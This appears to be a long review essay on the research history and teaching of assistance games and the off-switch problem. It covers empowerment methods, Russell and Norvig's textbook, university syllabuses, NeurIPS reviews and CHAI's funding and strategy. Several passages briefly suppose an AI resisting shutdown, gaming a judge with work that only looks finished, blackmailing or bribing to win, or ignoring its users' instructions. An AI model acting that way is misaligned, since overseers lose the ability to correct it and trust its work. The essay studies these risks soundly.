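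Du and colleagues define the assistant's reward, in general, as its ordinary reward, such as for avoiding collisions, plus the person's empowerment times a weight that the designer sets. In NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), the reviewers credited the method with good results in a toy simulation and a user study, but considered the simplicity of both a limitation.

Estimating empowerment gets difficult in larger worlds, where the number of possible futures explodes. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, dealt with this by measuring the influence that the person actually has when she behaves as she normally does. They call it effective empowerment:

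effective empowerment = expected sum over time of γᵗ × I(her action now; a future state, given the present state)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing her action improves a prediction of the future. Suppose she goes left or right equally often, but a block in the left-hand path means she ends up in the same place either way. Knowing her choice then doesn't help predict where she ends up, so I is 0. If the assistant moves the block, I rises to 1 bit. The method trains one network to predict the future from the situation and her action, and another to predict it from the situation alone. The assistant's reward is the difference between their scores.

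If the assistant is far-sighted enough, raising effective empowerment provably also raises a guaranteed minimum for the person's average reward. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world and that she could eventually reach any of those states. The guarantee therefore applies to her average reward across all possible goals, and may not hold for the goal she actually has.

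In a grid world where the assistant moves obstacles out of a person's way, the new method matched *AvE* with two obstacles and did much better with five or more. The tests also included the cooking game, with a simulated person who imitated human players.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | *AvE* | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
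| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The method beat its rivals in every kitchen, but the best of them did no better, or barely better, than an assistant that moved at random. One rival did infer a reward, but it was much weaker than AssistanceZero, which came out the following year. No real people took part in the experiments.

Myers and colleagues acknowledge several problems with the idea. Having a child limits where a couple can go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant that tried to stop them having one for that reason. The assistant also serves a particular person, and giving that person more power may take it from someone else. Anyone could reverse the sign of the objective and train a machine to weaken a political opponent. An assistant that can limit what it observes may also score well without helping.

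A machine that aims to empower a person seems to have a reason to leave its off switch alone, because someone who can use the switch has more influence than someone who can't. Effective empowerment weakens that reason because it counts only what the person tends to do. If she presses the switch on average once in a thousand steps, her choice carries at most about 0.011 bits per step, compared with 1 bit for a choice she makes either way equally often. The older measure counts the most influence she could have, so it gives the switch full weight even if she rarely presses it. Neither method keeps a belief about her goal, so the original mechanism is weakened, although the aim of leaving people in control is close to Russell's.

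Goal inference and empowerment can also overlap. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls its goal-inferring robot "maximally empowering" because a person can use it to reach any goal, whatever the robot believed at first. Work on empowerment has moved on to language models. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists empowerment research beside AssistanceZero and includes *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* by Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers, Dragan and others among the newer papers.

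### From building blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a way to apply assistance games to language models but report no results. The actions in the game would be the person's and the assistant's messages, and the state would be the conversation so far. The hidden θ would be a written task description drawn from a large collection. One language model would play the person, and another would read the task description at the end and judge whether the assistant had done the task. In a version for programmers, θ would be a set of tests that the finished code has to pass, some of them hidden from the person as well.

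They expect such an assistant to ask questions, because it would be scored on the whole conversation and wouldn't know the task at the start. It would also gain less from deception, since fooling the simulated person wouldn't fool the judge. The programming assistant would have a reason to look for bugs the person hadn't noticed.

The plan depends on three substitutes. The collection of tasks replaces the prior, so a user whose goal isn't in it could run into Carey's problem. The simulated user has to behave like real ones, and the Minecraft results show how much worse an assistant performs when it trains with the wrong kind of user. The judge matters most, because an assistant could learn to satisfy it with work that only looks finished, as can happen with human annotators in RLHF.

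AssistanceZero is a working example of the combination of deep learning and search that Russell suggested to Yudkowsky in 2022. But its Minecraft game is the kind of fully specified world in which Yudkowsky had expected training to work, since the program can count how many blocks are wrong. Nobody can count the errors in a conversation, and the score would come from another language model's judgment. Laidlaw and colleagues leave a conversational version to future work and report no use of their method in a deployed assistant.

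## The standard textbook and university courses

Most students of AI will never read a paper on assistance games, but many will use *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook that Russell and Peter Norvig first published in 1995. Its publisher, Pearson, claims on its product page, *Artificial Intelligence*, that more than 1,500 universities use the book. The recommendation site Five Books, on its page *Artificial Intelligence*, counts it among the top-ranked AI textbooks in the Open Syllabus Project, which collects course reading lists. The third edition came out in 2009, seven years before the paper that defined assistance games, and the fourth in April 2020.

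### What changed in the fourth edition

The third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* had six pages on the ethics and risks of developing AI, in its second-to-last chapter. In those pages, Russell and Norvig mainly surveyed what others had written about existential risk and the "singularity", a point at which machines begin to improve themselves beyond human control. The vacuum robot in the 2016 paper's introduction also comes from the third edition, so they had already warned readers about badly chosen rewards. But they still defined AI in terms of machines with given objectives.

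The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) changed its definition of AI systems to a general one that allows the machine to be uncertain about the objectives of the people it works for, according to Pearson's page for the book. The chapters changed to match the new definition.

| Subject | Third edition | Fourth edition (American numbering) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI | Section 26.3, near the end | Section 1.5, and a later chapter on philosophy, ethics and safety |
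| Last topic in Chapter 16, on simple decisions | Expert systems | Unknown preferences, with the off-switch result |
| Decisions by several agents | Two sections of Chapter 17 | Chapter 18, with assistance games |
| Inferring goals from behaviour | No section | A section of Chapter 22 |
| Robots that work with people | No section | A section of the robotics chapter |

Anca Dragan, a co-inventor of the assistance game, joined the contributing writers for this edition. Michael Wooldridge, who studies multi-agent systems, worked on Chapter 18. Readers outside the United States may have the global edition, where the three chapters on preferences, games and inferred goals are numbered 15, 17 and 23.

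In the first chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig now argue in their own voice for machines that are uncertain about their objectives. Their example of a simple goal that fails is telling a self-driving car to be safe. Any trip carries some risk from other drivers, so a car designed only for safety would stay in the garage. A designer has to decide how much risk a trip is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake for its passenger. They consider such questions especially difficult when robots interact with people, which is why the robot arms in the earlier studies had to learn from their users.

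A designer in a laboratory can correct a wrong objective by resetting the system and trying again. Russell and Norvig argue that this stops working once the system is out in the world, and that a wrong objective does more harm the more intelligent the system is. Even in chess, where winning seems to be a complete objective, a machine able to reason beyond the board might blackmail its opponent or bribe the audience to rustle paper while the opponent is thinking. Russell and Norvig point out that this behavior follows from making winning the only goal, and is neither stupid nor insane.

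In Section 1.5 they discuss loss of control. Gorillas and humans descend from a common ancestor, and gorillas now have almost no say in their own future. They write that if success in AI would put humans in the gorillas' position, then perhaps people should stop working on it and give up the benefits. They see a way to avoid losing control because people design these machines, so a machine takeover would result from a design failure. To correct it, they propose a machine that knows it doesn't know the whole objective. Such a machine has a reason to ask permission, watch what people choose, and defer to them.

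The treatment preserves the safety purpose because it hides the goal from the machine, has the machine defer because it is uncertain, and gives the risk of losing control as the reason for this design.

Norvig seems to have emphasised different things when he presented the new edition. According to a summary of his talk by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, he said that the hard part of AI is deciding what to optimise rather than finding the algorithm. The summary lists ethics, fairness, privacy, diversity and lethal autonomous weapons as subjects that have become more prominent. The list doesn't include loss of control, but the summary is short and may have left it out.

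### The chapters in between

Near the end of Section 1.5, Russell and Norvig admit that, despite their new definition, almost all of the book's technical material assumes a fixed objective because almost all AI research has done so. They call the field's use of this assumption "perhaps unfortunate" and describe the work on uncertain objectives as "some early results".

In the global edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, the sections on the risks and benefits of AI, unknown preferences, inferring goals, and humans and robots fill about 17 of some 1,050 pages of main text, according to the contents pages. Assistance games have no section title of their own and share a 46-page chapter with the rest of game theory. A student who works through search, planning, decision processes and machine learning will spend nearly all of that time on machines whose objectives are fully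 specified.

No later edition has changed this, and Pearson's American catalogue still offered the fourth edition in July 2026. Pearson's dates for new formats and printings cause some confusion. Pearson's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) dates the American version to December 2021, and Pearson's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates the global version to July 2024, but both are the fourth edition. The Pulse Gazette's online article *Stuart Russell's 2026 AI Update Rewrites the Rulebook* announces a "2026 fourth edition" that overturns the old framework of defining an objective and optimising it, but Russell and Norvig made that change in 2020.

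### "If and only if"

Russell and Norvig overstate a theorem in their first chapter when they write that Chapter 16 shows a machine has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". The proof covers a robot, Robbie, that can either book an expensive hotel room for a busy woman, Harriet, or ask her first. Russell had used a similar numerical example in *Human Compatible*. The room's value to the customer is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking it outright is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks, she accepts 60 per cent of the time and gains 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

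The "if" half fails when the robot knows the action is good but not how good. If the room's value could be anything from 10 to 60, asking and booking are both worth 35, so Robbie has no incentive to ask.

Even then, the result depends on two assumptions from the original off-switch game: Harriet answers correctly, and asking her has no downside. With the original range of −40 to 60, Robbie does better by booking without asking if Harriet is wrong more than about 31 per cent of the time. The same is true if she never errs but the interruption lowers her utility by more than 8, which is relevant here because the example is about someone who is busy.

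The "only if" half fails because a machine can have other reasons to wait. In the file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues, the AI is uncertain about the person's operating system but not about her objective. When it has the modern code, running it immediately is worth 0 on average, but waiting for her decision is worth 2.5 if she can infer which code it has. Nayebi's machine would also wait, because it defers by rule.

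The claim would be more exact if it were limited to a single decision in which the person answers correctly and asking her doesn't reduce the payoff. A robot that shares her payoff then prefers asking to going ahead exactly when it thinks the action might be bad for her. That result is sound for a chapter on simple decisions, but the first chapter, which more students will read, states it for machines in general.

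In their chapter on philosophy and ethics, Russell and Norvig acknowledge two problems with relying on Harriet's answers. People's choices depend on their preferences through complicated mental processes, which makes the preferences hard to infer. People may also lack consistent preferences, either as individuals or as a group.

### Two semesters of the same course

CS 188 is an introductory AI course at the University of California, Berkeley, where researchers invented the assistance game. Russell taught it with Dawn Song in spring 2021 and gave a lecture on where the field was going. In his slides, *The Future of AI*, he expects AI systems eventually to make better decisions than humans, and asks how people can forever keep control of entities more powerful than themselves. He calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its own objectives, and beneficial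 to the extent that they can be expected to achieve ours. He argues that smarter AI leads to worse outcomes if its objective is fixed, but to better ones in an assistance game.

His example of a wrong objective already in use is maximising clicks on social media. An algorithm with this objective learns what people want, but it can also get more clicks by making people more predictable. The slides recount an exchange with someone labelled "FB", presumably from Facebook, who said that only a very stupid person would give a powerful system the wrong objective. When Russell mentioned clicks, the person replied that the company had stopped using them as its sole objective. Asked why, the person said they had been the wrong objective.

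He then presents the game. His slide says that when both players choose well, the human teaches, and the robot learns, asks questions, asks permission, defers, and allows itself to be switched off. The next slides give two theorems, one that the robot has a positive incentive to let people switch it off and one that it is "provably beneficial". The slides closely match those for a talk that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, except that the 2019 version has "Basic CIRL game" where the lecture has "Basic assistance game". Berkeley undergraduates therefore saw much the same argument as the readers of an organisation concerned with catastrophic risk.

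Like the textbook's first chapter, these slides make deference look more automatic than it is in the proofs. Neither teaching nor deference is guaranteed when the human makes mistakes or the robot's prior is wrong. Russell does list people's limited reasoning, emotions and changeable preferences as subjects of ongoing research, along with the problem of serving many people at once. He also warns that misuse and overuse of AI are "completely unsolved".

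Russell ends the lecture by claiming that this work "isn't 'AI safety' or 'AI Ethics,' it's AI". He means that the field should be rebuilt, including search, constraint satisfaction, planning, Markov decision processes, supervised learning, reinforcement learning and robotics. Each of these currently assumes that somebody supplies the goal, cost, loss or reward.

Route-finding shows what rebuilding one of these parts would involve. A search algorithm normally receives the cost of every step. Suppose instead, for illustration, that the passenger minds paying a toll as much as either 2 or 20 extra minutes of driving, and that the two are equally likely in the planner's model. The toll road saves 8 minutes, so its net benefit is either +6 or −12 minutes, for an average of −3. A planner that replaces the unknown cost with its mean takes the free road. If the passenger minds a question as much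 as 1 extra minute of driving, a planner that can ask gains an average of 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2 minutes over the free road. But asking changes only the planner's information, not the car's position, so the algorithm has to search through possible beliefs as well as possible places, and the methods in the search chapters don't do that.

The next semester, two other inventors of the assistance game taught the course. In their opening *CS 188* lecture, Dragan and Abbeel (2021) define being rational as "maximally achieving pre-defined goals" and suggest "computational rationality" as a better name for the course. They recommend Russell and Norvig's book for further reading but don't require it, and they warn that their presentation won't necessarily follow it. The topics they list are search, planning, reinforcement learning, constraint satisfaction, probabilistic inference and a little supervised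 learning.

The opening lecture covered which dangers people should and shouldn't worry about, and how to fix the ones worth worrying about. Defining rationality in terms of expected utility is also compatible with assistance games, since the robot in such a game maximises expected utility. But Russell wants to remove the assumption of "pre-defined goals". The course's format may help explain why that assumption stayed. A program marks the homework and the five projects, in which students write agents for games such as Pac-Man, and it can only mark an agent against a score that somebody has fixed in advance.

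### Where other courses put the game

Daniel Brown taught a graduate course at the University of Utah, *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, on how to get AI systems to do what people actually want. Its schedule, whose dates match the autumn of 2023, includes a large share of the research on assistance games and related methods, spread over several topics.

| Date | Session | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Shared autonomy and assistance | Two papers on robots that help a person steer, including Javdani and colleagues' |
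| 1 November | Optimal teaching | The 2016 paper on assistance games and Fisac and colleagues' paper on teaching and interpretation |
| 13 November | Problems in specifying rewards | *Inverse Reward Design* and a paper on machines that learn the wrong goal |
| 20 November | Existential AI risk | An overview of catastrophic AI risks |

The classification is reasonable, since both papers in the teaching session work out how a person would teach a robot. But nearly three weeks separate the game from the session on existential risk, and the off-switch paper isn't on the schedule. A student who did only the readings would learn the game as a theory of good demonstrations, so the schedule shifts its purpose from safety to teaching. Hadfield-Menell may well have connected the game to existential risk in his guest lecture on 29 November, though.

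This reading of the paper goes back to its early years. The abstract for a 2017 Cambridge seminar on the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues starts with value alignment, described as matching an AI system's values to its operator's. It then previews an algorithm for finding good teaching strategies, and doesn't mention control or shutdown.

Brown also taught inverse reinforcement learning in an introductory AI class. The slides for Brown's *Imitation Learning and Inverse RL* motivate it with the remark that "Reward engineering is hard!", and propose learning from demonstrations because showing a machine what to do is often easier. Russell starts from the same difficulty and concludes that a capable machine with a badly written reward could escape human control. An engineer who wants a robot to work has reason to use demonstrations even without Russell's concern about control.

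The wider motive has survived in some engineering courses. In 2022, a presentation in a robot-learning course at the University of Texas opened with the same warning from Wiener as the 2016 paper. The course gave presenters some encouragement to look beyond the technical problem. Cohen's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier slide deck from the course, still contains the template's instructions to explain a problem's significance for general-purpose robots and its potential impact on society.

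The most recent of these courses is Andrea Bajcsy's *Human Robot Interaction*, taught at Carnegie Mellon University in autumn 2025. Its schedule has a lecture on collaboration, assistance and coordination, then a session on shared autonomy that includes Javdani and colleagues' paper. Two later sessions treat the interaction between a person and a robot as a game, but the assigned papers are about self-driving cars that account for their effect on people when planning, and robots that influence people over time. The readings on alignment include work on learning from human feedback.

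Bajcsy assigns work on assistance, on games and on alignment without listing the 2016 paper that joined them. She may still teach the assistance game, since the schedule links to separate lecture notes for those sessions and an instructor can teach a model without assigning the paper that introduced it. The course also devotes earlier sessions to partially observable decision processes and to inferring people's intentions, which are the parts needed to build the game.

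These documents record what instructors planned to assign, which may differ from what they said in class, what students read or what the exams covered. These instructors are also more likely than most to teach this material, because Russell, Dragan and Abbeel invented the game and Bajcsy wrote several papers with Dragan. A handful of their syllabuses can't show how often other universities that use the textbook reach Chapter 18. Pearson's figure of 1,500 universities doesn't show that either, because an instructor can adopt the book and skip the chapter.

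Student slides give a better indication of what students learned. An undated set from a course assignment at Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana, summarises Russell's three principles and correctly explains why ordinary inverse reinforcement learning isn't enough. It then lists "Solves value alignment problem" and "Solves off-switch problem" among the achievements of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

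Both claims are wrong. The game defines the value alignment problem without solving it, and the off-switch theorem holds only under certain premises, as the hotel example shows. One set of slides can't represent a generation of students, but anyone who has read "if and only if" in Chapter 1 or seen the two theorems on a slide without their conditions could easily make the same mistakes. These students understood the safety purpose but had more confidence in the solution than the proofs support.

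## What reviewers, citing papers and research agendas say the work is for

The assistance game's first expert readers were the four anonymous NeurIPS reviewers of the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Their published reviews do not mention value alignment, which the Rose-Hulman students credited the game with solving.

### Four reviews

All four reviewers treated the paper as a model of how a robot learns from a person or cooperates with one. The first called it a model "for learning from demonstration problems". The second liked it as a general framework that covers both inverse reinforcement learning and optimal teaching. None raised long-term risk or asked whether the robot would accept correction, although the paper opens with Wiener's warning and cites Bostrom's book. The third reviewer made the only comment on that side of the paper, asking for the King Midas analogy to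 be explained because some readers might not know it.

The reviewers mostly asked for more evidence and better theory. The first wanted experiments with real data, and the third wanted important real-world scenarios and an example much earlier than page 6. The second found the theoretical results "quite straightforward", the third did not find them "particularly deep", and the fourth doubted the paper's novelty and technical quality.

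The fourth reviewer also thought that the central proof was wrong or unclear. In the proof, the robot can simulate the imaginary coordinator, but the reviewer objected that the coordinator also gives the human a decision rule, which the robot cannot do. The robot doesn't need to, because both players see everything the coordinator sees, so each can work out the coordinator's instructions and carry out their own part.

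The first reviewer asked whether teaching is worthwhile only because the human and the robot have different actions. That is true in the office-supply example. The robot's mixed batch contains 100 items and its other batches contain 90, so a person who likes both items almost equally gains by steering it to the mixed batch. If the robot could make only two items, as she does, she would make what she prefers. With θ at 0.49, two staples each would be worth 4 × 0.51 = 2.04, and one of each item from both players would be worth 2. But teaching doesn't always depend on different actions. In the paper's grid simulation, the human and the robot move in the same way, and teaching still reduced the robot's regret.

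The second reviewer found it strange that both players know the probability distribution over θ, and suggested reading it as the robot's own prior belief. In the game as defined, chance draws θ from the distribution that the robot starts with, so the robot's prior is correct by definition. If the distribution is only what the robot believes, it can be wrong. The reviewer raised this as a question about modelling, but safety critics would later attack the assumption that the prior is correct. Carey based his objection to the off-switch result the next year on the possibility that it is wrong.

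The paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could win acceptance without its reviewers mentioning long-term risk. That doesn't show they dismissed the risk, since reviewers for a machine-learning conference judge technical merit. The conference's page for the paper lists three keywords, on preference learning, game theory and active learning, and none on safety.

### What later work takes from the game

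The table below sorts fourteen works by what they take from the assistance game or its off-switch version, and by their stated purpose. Citation counts can't show what researchers use the game for, because they treat a paper that borrows a term the same as one that borrows a theorem. The selection is illustrative and favours work that develops the game, so its proportions don't apply to the citing literature as a whole.

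| Year | Work | Field | Use of the game | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Fisac and colleagues | Robotics | Method | Everyday coordination and long-term safety |
| 2018 | Malik and colleagues | Machine learning | Method | Harm from capable agents with the wrong goal |
| 2019 | Milli and Dragan | Machine learning | Method | Designers specify objectives badly |
| 2020 | Bobu and colleagues | Robotics | Passing citation | Robots that don't learn what people never meant |
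| 2020 | Du and colleagues | Machine learning | Method, which they then replace | Help that doesn't rely on guessing the goal |
| 2020 | Fickinger and colleagues | AI theory | Method | Value alignment with several people |
| 2023 | Yu and colleagues | Machine learning | Passing citation | Assistive partners |
| 2024 | Garber and colleagues | AI safety | Method | Machines that avoid shutdown |
| 2024 | Newman | Robotics | Vocabulary | Personal preferences about chores |
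| 2025 | Nayebi | AI safety | Method | Machines that stay under human control |
| 2025 | Laidlaw and colleagues | Machine learning | Method | Better assistants, and control of superintelligent AI |
| 2026 | Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | AI theory | Method | Coordination without a common language |
| 2026 | Wang and colleagues | Human–AI interaction | Vocabulary | Preserving human skill, and gradual disempowerment |
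| 2026 | *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* | Human–robot interaction | Method | Responsive robots, and long-term safety |

Ten of these works use the game as a method, and six of them mention the dangers of very capable or autonomous systems. Of the four that borrow its terms or cite it in passing, only the drone-coaching paper by Wang and colleagues raises a comparable concern. In this small group, researchers who use the mathematics are more likely to share the original worry about safety.

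The game's inventors present it as a safety tool in some papers and as a theory of teamwork in others. Dragan co-wrote the paper by Malik and colleagues, which raises concerns about capable agents with the wrong goal, but she also co-wrote three in the table that don't mention loss of control, one with Milli, one with Bobu and one with Du. Russell co-wrote the paper by Garber and colleagues on shutdown and the one by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues on coordination.

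Newman's thesis uses the term "value alignment" in a sense far from its use in AI safety. In the chapter "Evidence that value alignment requires continual personalization", the values are preferences about how to arrange objects. The thesis lists real robots, conflicting goals and more kinds of human behaviour as directions for future work. Its funders included the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, the Paralyzed Veterans of America and Meta, none of which exists to reduce risks from advanced AI. Yet the thesis committee included Andrea Bajcsy and Dylan Losey, who had worked on the robot arm that learns from pushes, and Bajcsy had trained at Russell's center.

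### A center that wanted to join the mainstream

This spread into robotics was partly deliberate. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, wanted the center's work to become part of ordinary AI research. Its grant page, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), gives the reasons for the five-year grant that started the center. Open Philanthropy expected the center to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, and hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI.

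The funder recorded a forecast with the grant, giving a 50 per cent chance that, two years later, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. The funder therefore counted the center's standing among other researchers as part of its success.

Some of the safety money went to robotics. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes two gifts, totalling $1,450,016, for a four-year project led by Dragan and Sergey Levine, who would each give it about a fifth of their time. They planned to start by studying how a badly specified objective can make a robotic system behave in undesirable ways. Open Philanthropy, which awarded the gifts, wanted to encourage top researchers to work on alignment and to build a pipeline of younger ones. It separately recommended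 $775,000 for Dragan's laboratory. The funders of a robotics paper by Dragan's students may therefore have had catastrophic risk in mind even if the paper doesn't mention it.

Russell and his staff write in *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored". They wanted uncertainty about human preferences to become the normal approach to AI, instead of an idea confined to a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". So they sent most of their research papers to the most selective mainstream conferences, including the main one on human–robot interaction, and they believe this helped make AI safety a respectable field.

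By that measure, the strategy worked. The paper on teaching by Fisac and colleagues took second place in a robotics symposium's award for ambitious ideas. A paper by Bobu and others on modelling human behaviour won best technical paper at the 2020 human–robot interaction conference. Attendance at the center's annual workshop grew from 30 in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it took place online. Just over half of the 2020 participants said it had led them to change their work significantly. That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because past participants recommend the people who attend, and it doesn't show what they changed.

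The center's list of achievements also shows how loosely it applied the term "assistance game". Under the heading "Assistance games with humans", Russell lists Carroll and colleagues' cooking-game paper among the first attempts to study such games with real people. But both cooks in that game know the goal, so the machine lacks the uncertainty about what the person wants that would give it a reason to defer. The entry makes sense only if the important thing about an assistance game is that a machine has to work with a real person.

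One of the progress report's four goals for influencing other researchers is "legitimacy building", which means being open about the aim of reducing risk, including in published research, so that others find it easier to do the same. The cooking-game paper and the 2017 robot-arm paper cover how to model people but never mention the risk, so they bring the method into the mainstream without advancing this goal. Publishing in mainstream venues can conflict with speaking openly about risk, since reviewers like those of 2016 give an author little reason to devote a page to long-term danger.

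The progress report is more careful on technical matters than the textbook Russell had published a few months earlier. The textbook's first chapter states the off-switch result without its conditions, which students need to know. The progress report, read by donors and specialists, calls the off-switch paper a "partial solution" because a machine with a wrong prior can still resist being switched off.

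### Where the researchers went

The center's 2020 and 2023 reports list where eight young researchers who trained there or with its faculty went next. Five took university posts: Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford, Jaime Fisac at Princeton, Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, Andrea Bajcsy at Carnegie Mellon, and Paria Rashidinejad as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley. Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis went to the AI company DeepMind, and Adam Gleave went to FAR.ai, a research company focused on AI safety.

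Several researchers kept safety as their stated subject. AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk, introduced Hadfield-Menell as a researcher on value alignment and discussed the 2016 paper, the off-switch paper and *Inverse Reward Design* with him as a single body of work on assistance games. Russell believes Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university hired after a job talk on the risks of misaligned AI and the center's new model. Shah worked at the center on how to make an AI system try to do what a person wants, and he started a weekly alignment newsletter that had more than 1,700 subscribers by 2020.

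The center counted the papers of those who went into robotics. Russell reports that 33 of the 44 papers Sadigh had written since July 2016 (75 per cent) and 12 of Fisac's 21 (57 per cent) were on topics directly related to the center's goals. He adds that most of Fisac's other papers deal with more traditional kinds of safety.

These are the center's own judgments, and they are generous. One of the four examples from Sadigh's work is a method for people with disabilities to control an assistive arm by joystick. Another aims to reduce congestion on roads that human drivers share with autonomous cars. Russell connects the traffic work to safety by arguing that many people and many AI systems will one day interact everywhere, perhaps with catastrophic results if nobody designs the incentives well. The argument is reasonable, but a reader of the traffic paper alone might not think of it. Sadigh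 also co-directed Stanford's AI safety center, so a researcher could write papers with purely practical aims and still work on safety.

By 2023 the center itself was describing assistance games more modestly. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists them first among five research areas and defines the topic as how AI systems can best learn from human instruction, "especially imperfect human instructions". The definition doesn't mention shutdown or deference. None of the dozen or so publications listed under Russell's name for that year has "assistance" in its title, although titles are a rough guide to content. The publications include a method for beating the best Go programs with a strategy that no human would fall for, and a way to stop recommendation systems from shifting people's preferences.

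The concern about control had become more public. In the same twelve months, Russell gave hundreds of talks and interviews, called for a pause in giant AI experiments, and met officials in Britain, the United States, China and the European Union. According to the 2023 report, he helped get recommendation systems classed as high-risk in the European Union's AI Act. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made governments willing to listen, and the center responded by giving more attention to regulation. Legislators now heard Russell's case for control whether or not roboticists repeated it.

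### A critic inside the center

Andrew Critch, who supervised students at the center and taught a course with Russell on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence, argued that much of this research would do little to prevent a catastrophe. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he scored ten fields by how much they help prevent AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction. He calls the scores "entirely subjective" but gives reasons for them. Five of the ten scores are below.

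| Field | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1/10 | Companies will mostly use it to model consumers |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | Companies will mostly use it to run fleets of machines |
| Minimising side effects | 4/10 | It has mostly studied accidents, while harm to outsiders matters more |
| Human–robot interaction | 6/10 | It makes researchers think about real people |
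| Interpretability | 8/10 | It can help institutions to understand and govern one another's systems |

The assistance game belongs to both preference learning, which Critch scores 1, and human–robot interaction, which he scores 6. He doesn't score the game itself, but his reasons suggest that its value depends on which part a researcher works on. He thinks safety researchers add little by improving methods for inferring what people want, because advertisers already pay for that work. He also thinks progress on alignment could do harm, because companies would release powerful systems sooner, leaving societies less time to agree on rules.

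Critch's deeper objection is that most alignment research studies one person and one machine, as the original assistance game does, while he expects the worst dangers to come from many people and institutions using many systems at once. He says that about half of his reason for writing was the worry that progress on the one-person, one-machine case would be inadequate. The center partly agreed. In his 2020 report, Russell argues that the two-player game can also represent humanity and its machines, each treated as a single player, but he accepts that having several of either adds complications. He includes cooperation among several AI systems in the center's future plans, citing as a reason a survey of research directions that Critch wrote with David Krueger.

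The cooking-game research doesn't answer this objection. Critch thinks the most useful multi-agent work would find ways for separately trained systems to cooperate when their goals compete, but the cooks in these games share one score. He also warns that machines that cooperate better with one another could gradually push people aside, which is a reason to prefer experiments with human partners over those in which agents play only with each other.

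Critch's case for human–robot interaction is the best argument that the spread of assistance games into robotics helped safety, and it doesn't depend on what roboticists write in their introductions. He thinks AI would be better for the world if most of its researchers moved into human–robot interaction, because they would have to think more often about people's desires, values and vulnerabilities. Robots also act in ways too complex for the people around them to follow in detail, and he expects society to have the same difficulty with advanced AI. His one reservation is that some researchers in the field study how robots can deceive people.

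If Critch is right, checking whether an author gives loss of control as a reason for the work will miss some of its benefit. Newman's thesis never mentions loss of control, but it studies at length what people do when a machine helps them. Critch offers no evidence, though, that such work changes what researchers care about. Bajcsy and Fisac both worked on robot arms and later wrote about human–AI safety, but they may have brought their concern about safety into robotics instead of finding it there. Both had been close to Russell's center from the start, and Fisac's interest in its mission began with a course that Russell taught in 2016.

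### When usefulness and deference conflict

The remaining possibility is that nothing was absorbed, because the game always had two purposes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask in their abstract for a system that is helpful to people and poses "no unwarranted risks". Russell's funding was similarly mixed when the center began. Besides the Future of Life Institute's grant, Open Philanthropy's page lists about $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. On this view, a better robot arm fulfils half of the original programme, and it is unfair to call such work "diluted". This explains the inventors' behaviour better than the view that the safety purpose was lost, since they wrote papers on both helpfulness and safety throughout.

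The practical purpose had more support than the safety purpose. Reviewers asked for real data and practical scenarios, companies want assistants that understand their customers, and disabled users need robotic arms that work. Far fewer people had a reason to fund a proof that a machine will let itself be switched off, and most of the money for that came from donors who already feared losing control of AI. Ordinary incentives would have been enough to develop the practical work, so its growth is weak evidence that the safety work prospered too.

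The two purposes also conflict over obedience. Commenting on the obedience paper by Milli and colleagues in his 2020 report, Russell argues that because the most useful machine sometimes disobeys, economic pressure for efficiency tends to produce systems that "sometimes ignore the instructions of their human users".

The conflict appears only once the machine has learned a good deal. After a year of watching its user, a household robot will usually be right about where the plates go, and its questions become an interruption. A designer who cares only about convenience would then remove the questions, but one who worries that the robot has learned something wrong, or that its model leaves out something the user cares about, would want it to keep accepting the user's corrections even when it is confident that the user is mistaken. Most of the robotics and game studies ended within about an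 hour, long before their machines had learned that much, so the researchers never had to choose.
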